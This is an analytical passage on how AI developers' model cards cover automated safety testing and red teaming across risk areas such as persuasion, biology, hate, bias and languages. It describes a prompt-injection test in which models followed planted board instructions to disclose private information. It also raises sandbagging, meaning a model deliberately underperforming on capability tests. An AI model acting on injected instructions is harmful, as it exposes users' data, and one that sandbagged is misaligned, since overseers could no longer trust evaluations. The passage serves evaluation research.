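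Another OpenAI test is hard to assign to a single row. The model must complete a browsing task without an internet connection, but it can reach a simulated message board containing instructions that encourage it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI treats this as a test of unintended communication between agents, but it closely resembles a test of indirect prompt injection. OpenAI also revised the environment repeatedly to provoke bad behaviour, so people had adapted the attack before the test began. The five-level scale doesn't capture this adaptation.

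For persuasion, Anthropic measures both whether Claude will help with a covert influence campaign and how well it could run one. The released version of Opus 5 refused the tasks, which counts as a level 2 safety test. To measure capability, Anthropic also tested a version with its refusals removed and judged it well below the level needed to run an operation by itself.

Anthropic also introduced multi-turn election tests with Opus 5. Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline answers on them than Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower than Opus 5, but the difference was within the margin of error. Google covers harmful manipulation in its report on the severe risks of Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI does not list persuasion among the main safety tests for Astra.

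All these tests measure whether a model would or could help someone persuade other people. A company might also want to know whether the model pushes its own users towards an opinion. That is harder to measure with harmful requests, because the model might do it when a user has only asked for a summary of the news.

### Images, speech and languages

OpenAI gives Astra prohibited requests that combine text and images, using tests that date from ChatGPT agent in July 2025. OpenAI reports that Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Google's automated image score for Gemini 3.1 Pro is also at level 2.

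These cards cover speech much less than the GPT-4o card did. No heading in the Astra card mentions it. The limited coverage is understandable for Opus 5, which Anthropic says outputs only text, but a voice product built on any of these models would still need its own tests, as GPT-4o did.

Google reports an automated multilingual safety score, and Meta tested Llama 3 with fixed prompts in each of its supported languages. The headings in the Opus 5 card mention languages only under capabilities, where three benchmarks test the model's knowledge and skills. High scores on those benchmarks wouldn't show that the model refuses dangerous requests in the same languages.

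### Capability tests and trials with people

The biology chapters of recent cards describe many automated tests, but most of them are not adversarial. In Anthropic's Opus 5 card, about five of the roughly 12 pages on chemical and biological evaluations cover a single task, in which Claude has to model and design RNA sequences. In another task, it has to predict whether modified versions of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, will assemble properly.

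OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card covers capabilities and safeguards in separate chapters. The biology part of the capability chapter has one group of tests for "High" capability, one for "Critical" capability and one for additional information.

Both kinds of test can also give false reassurance, but for different reasons. A model may score low on a capability test because it deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or refuse in red teaming because the attacker was too weak. In the newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than before on the tests for High biological capability and raises sandbagging as a possible concern, but offers no evidence that it happened.

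Anthropic's exercise with people using Mythos 5.2 included a rare-earth elements scenario as well as the bacteriophage one. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that 14 of the 16 participants in the rare-earth scenario thought they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Teams also reported problems with the product and its tools, so a product with fewer problems might have helped them more. The quoted results are weaker evidence than a controlled uplift trial would provide, because they rely on estimates by participants and graders instead of a comparison with people who worked without the model.

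The table excludes capability tests because a model can answer a hundred thousand biology questions without anyone trying to break its safeguards. Counting those tests would give the misleading impression that most developers had highly automated testing for biology.

### What makes a category easy to automate

Three conditions seem to help automated testing. The first is that a machine can recognise a failure, such as a leaked passport number or a working exploit. An attacker model that learns from its successes needs this signal thousands of times, faster than a person could supply it.

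The second is that another attempt takes little money or time. Google could build a successful injection for under $10, while the biologists who attacked GPT-5 needed about eight hours for each possible jailbreak. Fixed tests are also easy to rerun on the next model, but they become less useful as models approach perfect scores. OpenAI has retired two older prompt-injection tests for this reason and now uses one in which GPT-Red writes the attacks. Astra already scores above 99% on it, so that test may soon need replacing too.

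The third condition is that the developer can lawfully create and keep the test material. Invented passport numbers and practice servers harm nobody, but sexual material about children is illegal to produce or possess in many countries, even for a test. An attacker model searching for ways to produce such material might succeed, and the developer would then have created it.

### Rows that don't fit

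Hate meets all three conditions reasonably well, since classifiers can recognise offensive language, and text attacks take few resources to produce and are usually lawful. Yet every developer in the table is at level 2. The most likely explanation is that developers give other risks higher priority. OpenAI concentrates its largest searches on biology and cyber because it thinks harm in these areas could be severe and large-scale. Developers may also think that conversations from real use cover hate well enough.

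In biology, a machine can't easily judge whether instructions for a pathogen would work, and storing correct answers is risky. OpenAI still reaches level 5 because an automated search can look for answers that break its policy or get past a classifier, and leave the rest to specialists. A jailbreak that produces a confident but wrong answer may therefore count as a success until an expert reads it.

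Mental health testing also lacks a simple sign of failure, since a good answer depends on what the user has already said. Automation is attractive here partly because a developer can't ethically test an unfinished model on thousands of suicidal people. Actors could play these users, but they would be slow and expensive, and might find the work distressing.

Bias tests are easy to run and often easy to grade, but an attacker that looks for single bad answers is poorly suited to them because bias is a difference in how a model treats groups. Suppose an attacker finds 50 requests from conservatives that a model refuses. Those refusals don't show bias if the model also refuses all 50 when they are rewritten from a liberal point of view. A large, balanced set of fixed questions may therefore be better than a clever attacker, though an attacker could be useful if it searched for matched pairs of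 requests that get very different answers.

The law only partly explains the limited automated testing for child safety. Franco's automated searches included child-safety goals in text, so developers could probably automate some of this testing too. They would need legal advice about which goals to include and what to do with the model's answers.

The gap in automated testing for languages other than English is the hardest one in the table to explain. Translation is cheap, the test material is as lawful as it is in English, and current models can both attack and grade in many languages. Graders may be less reliable in languages with little training data, but that wouldn't prevent adaptive tests in Spanish or Mandarin.
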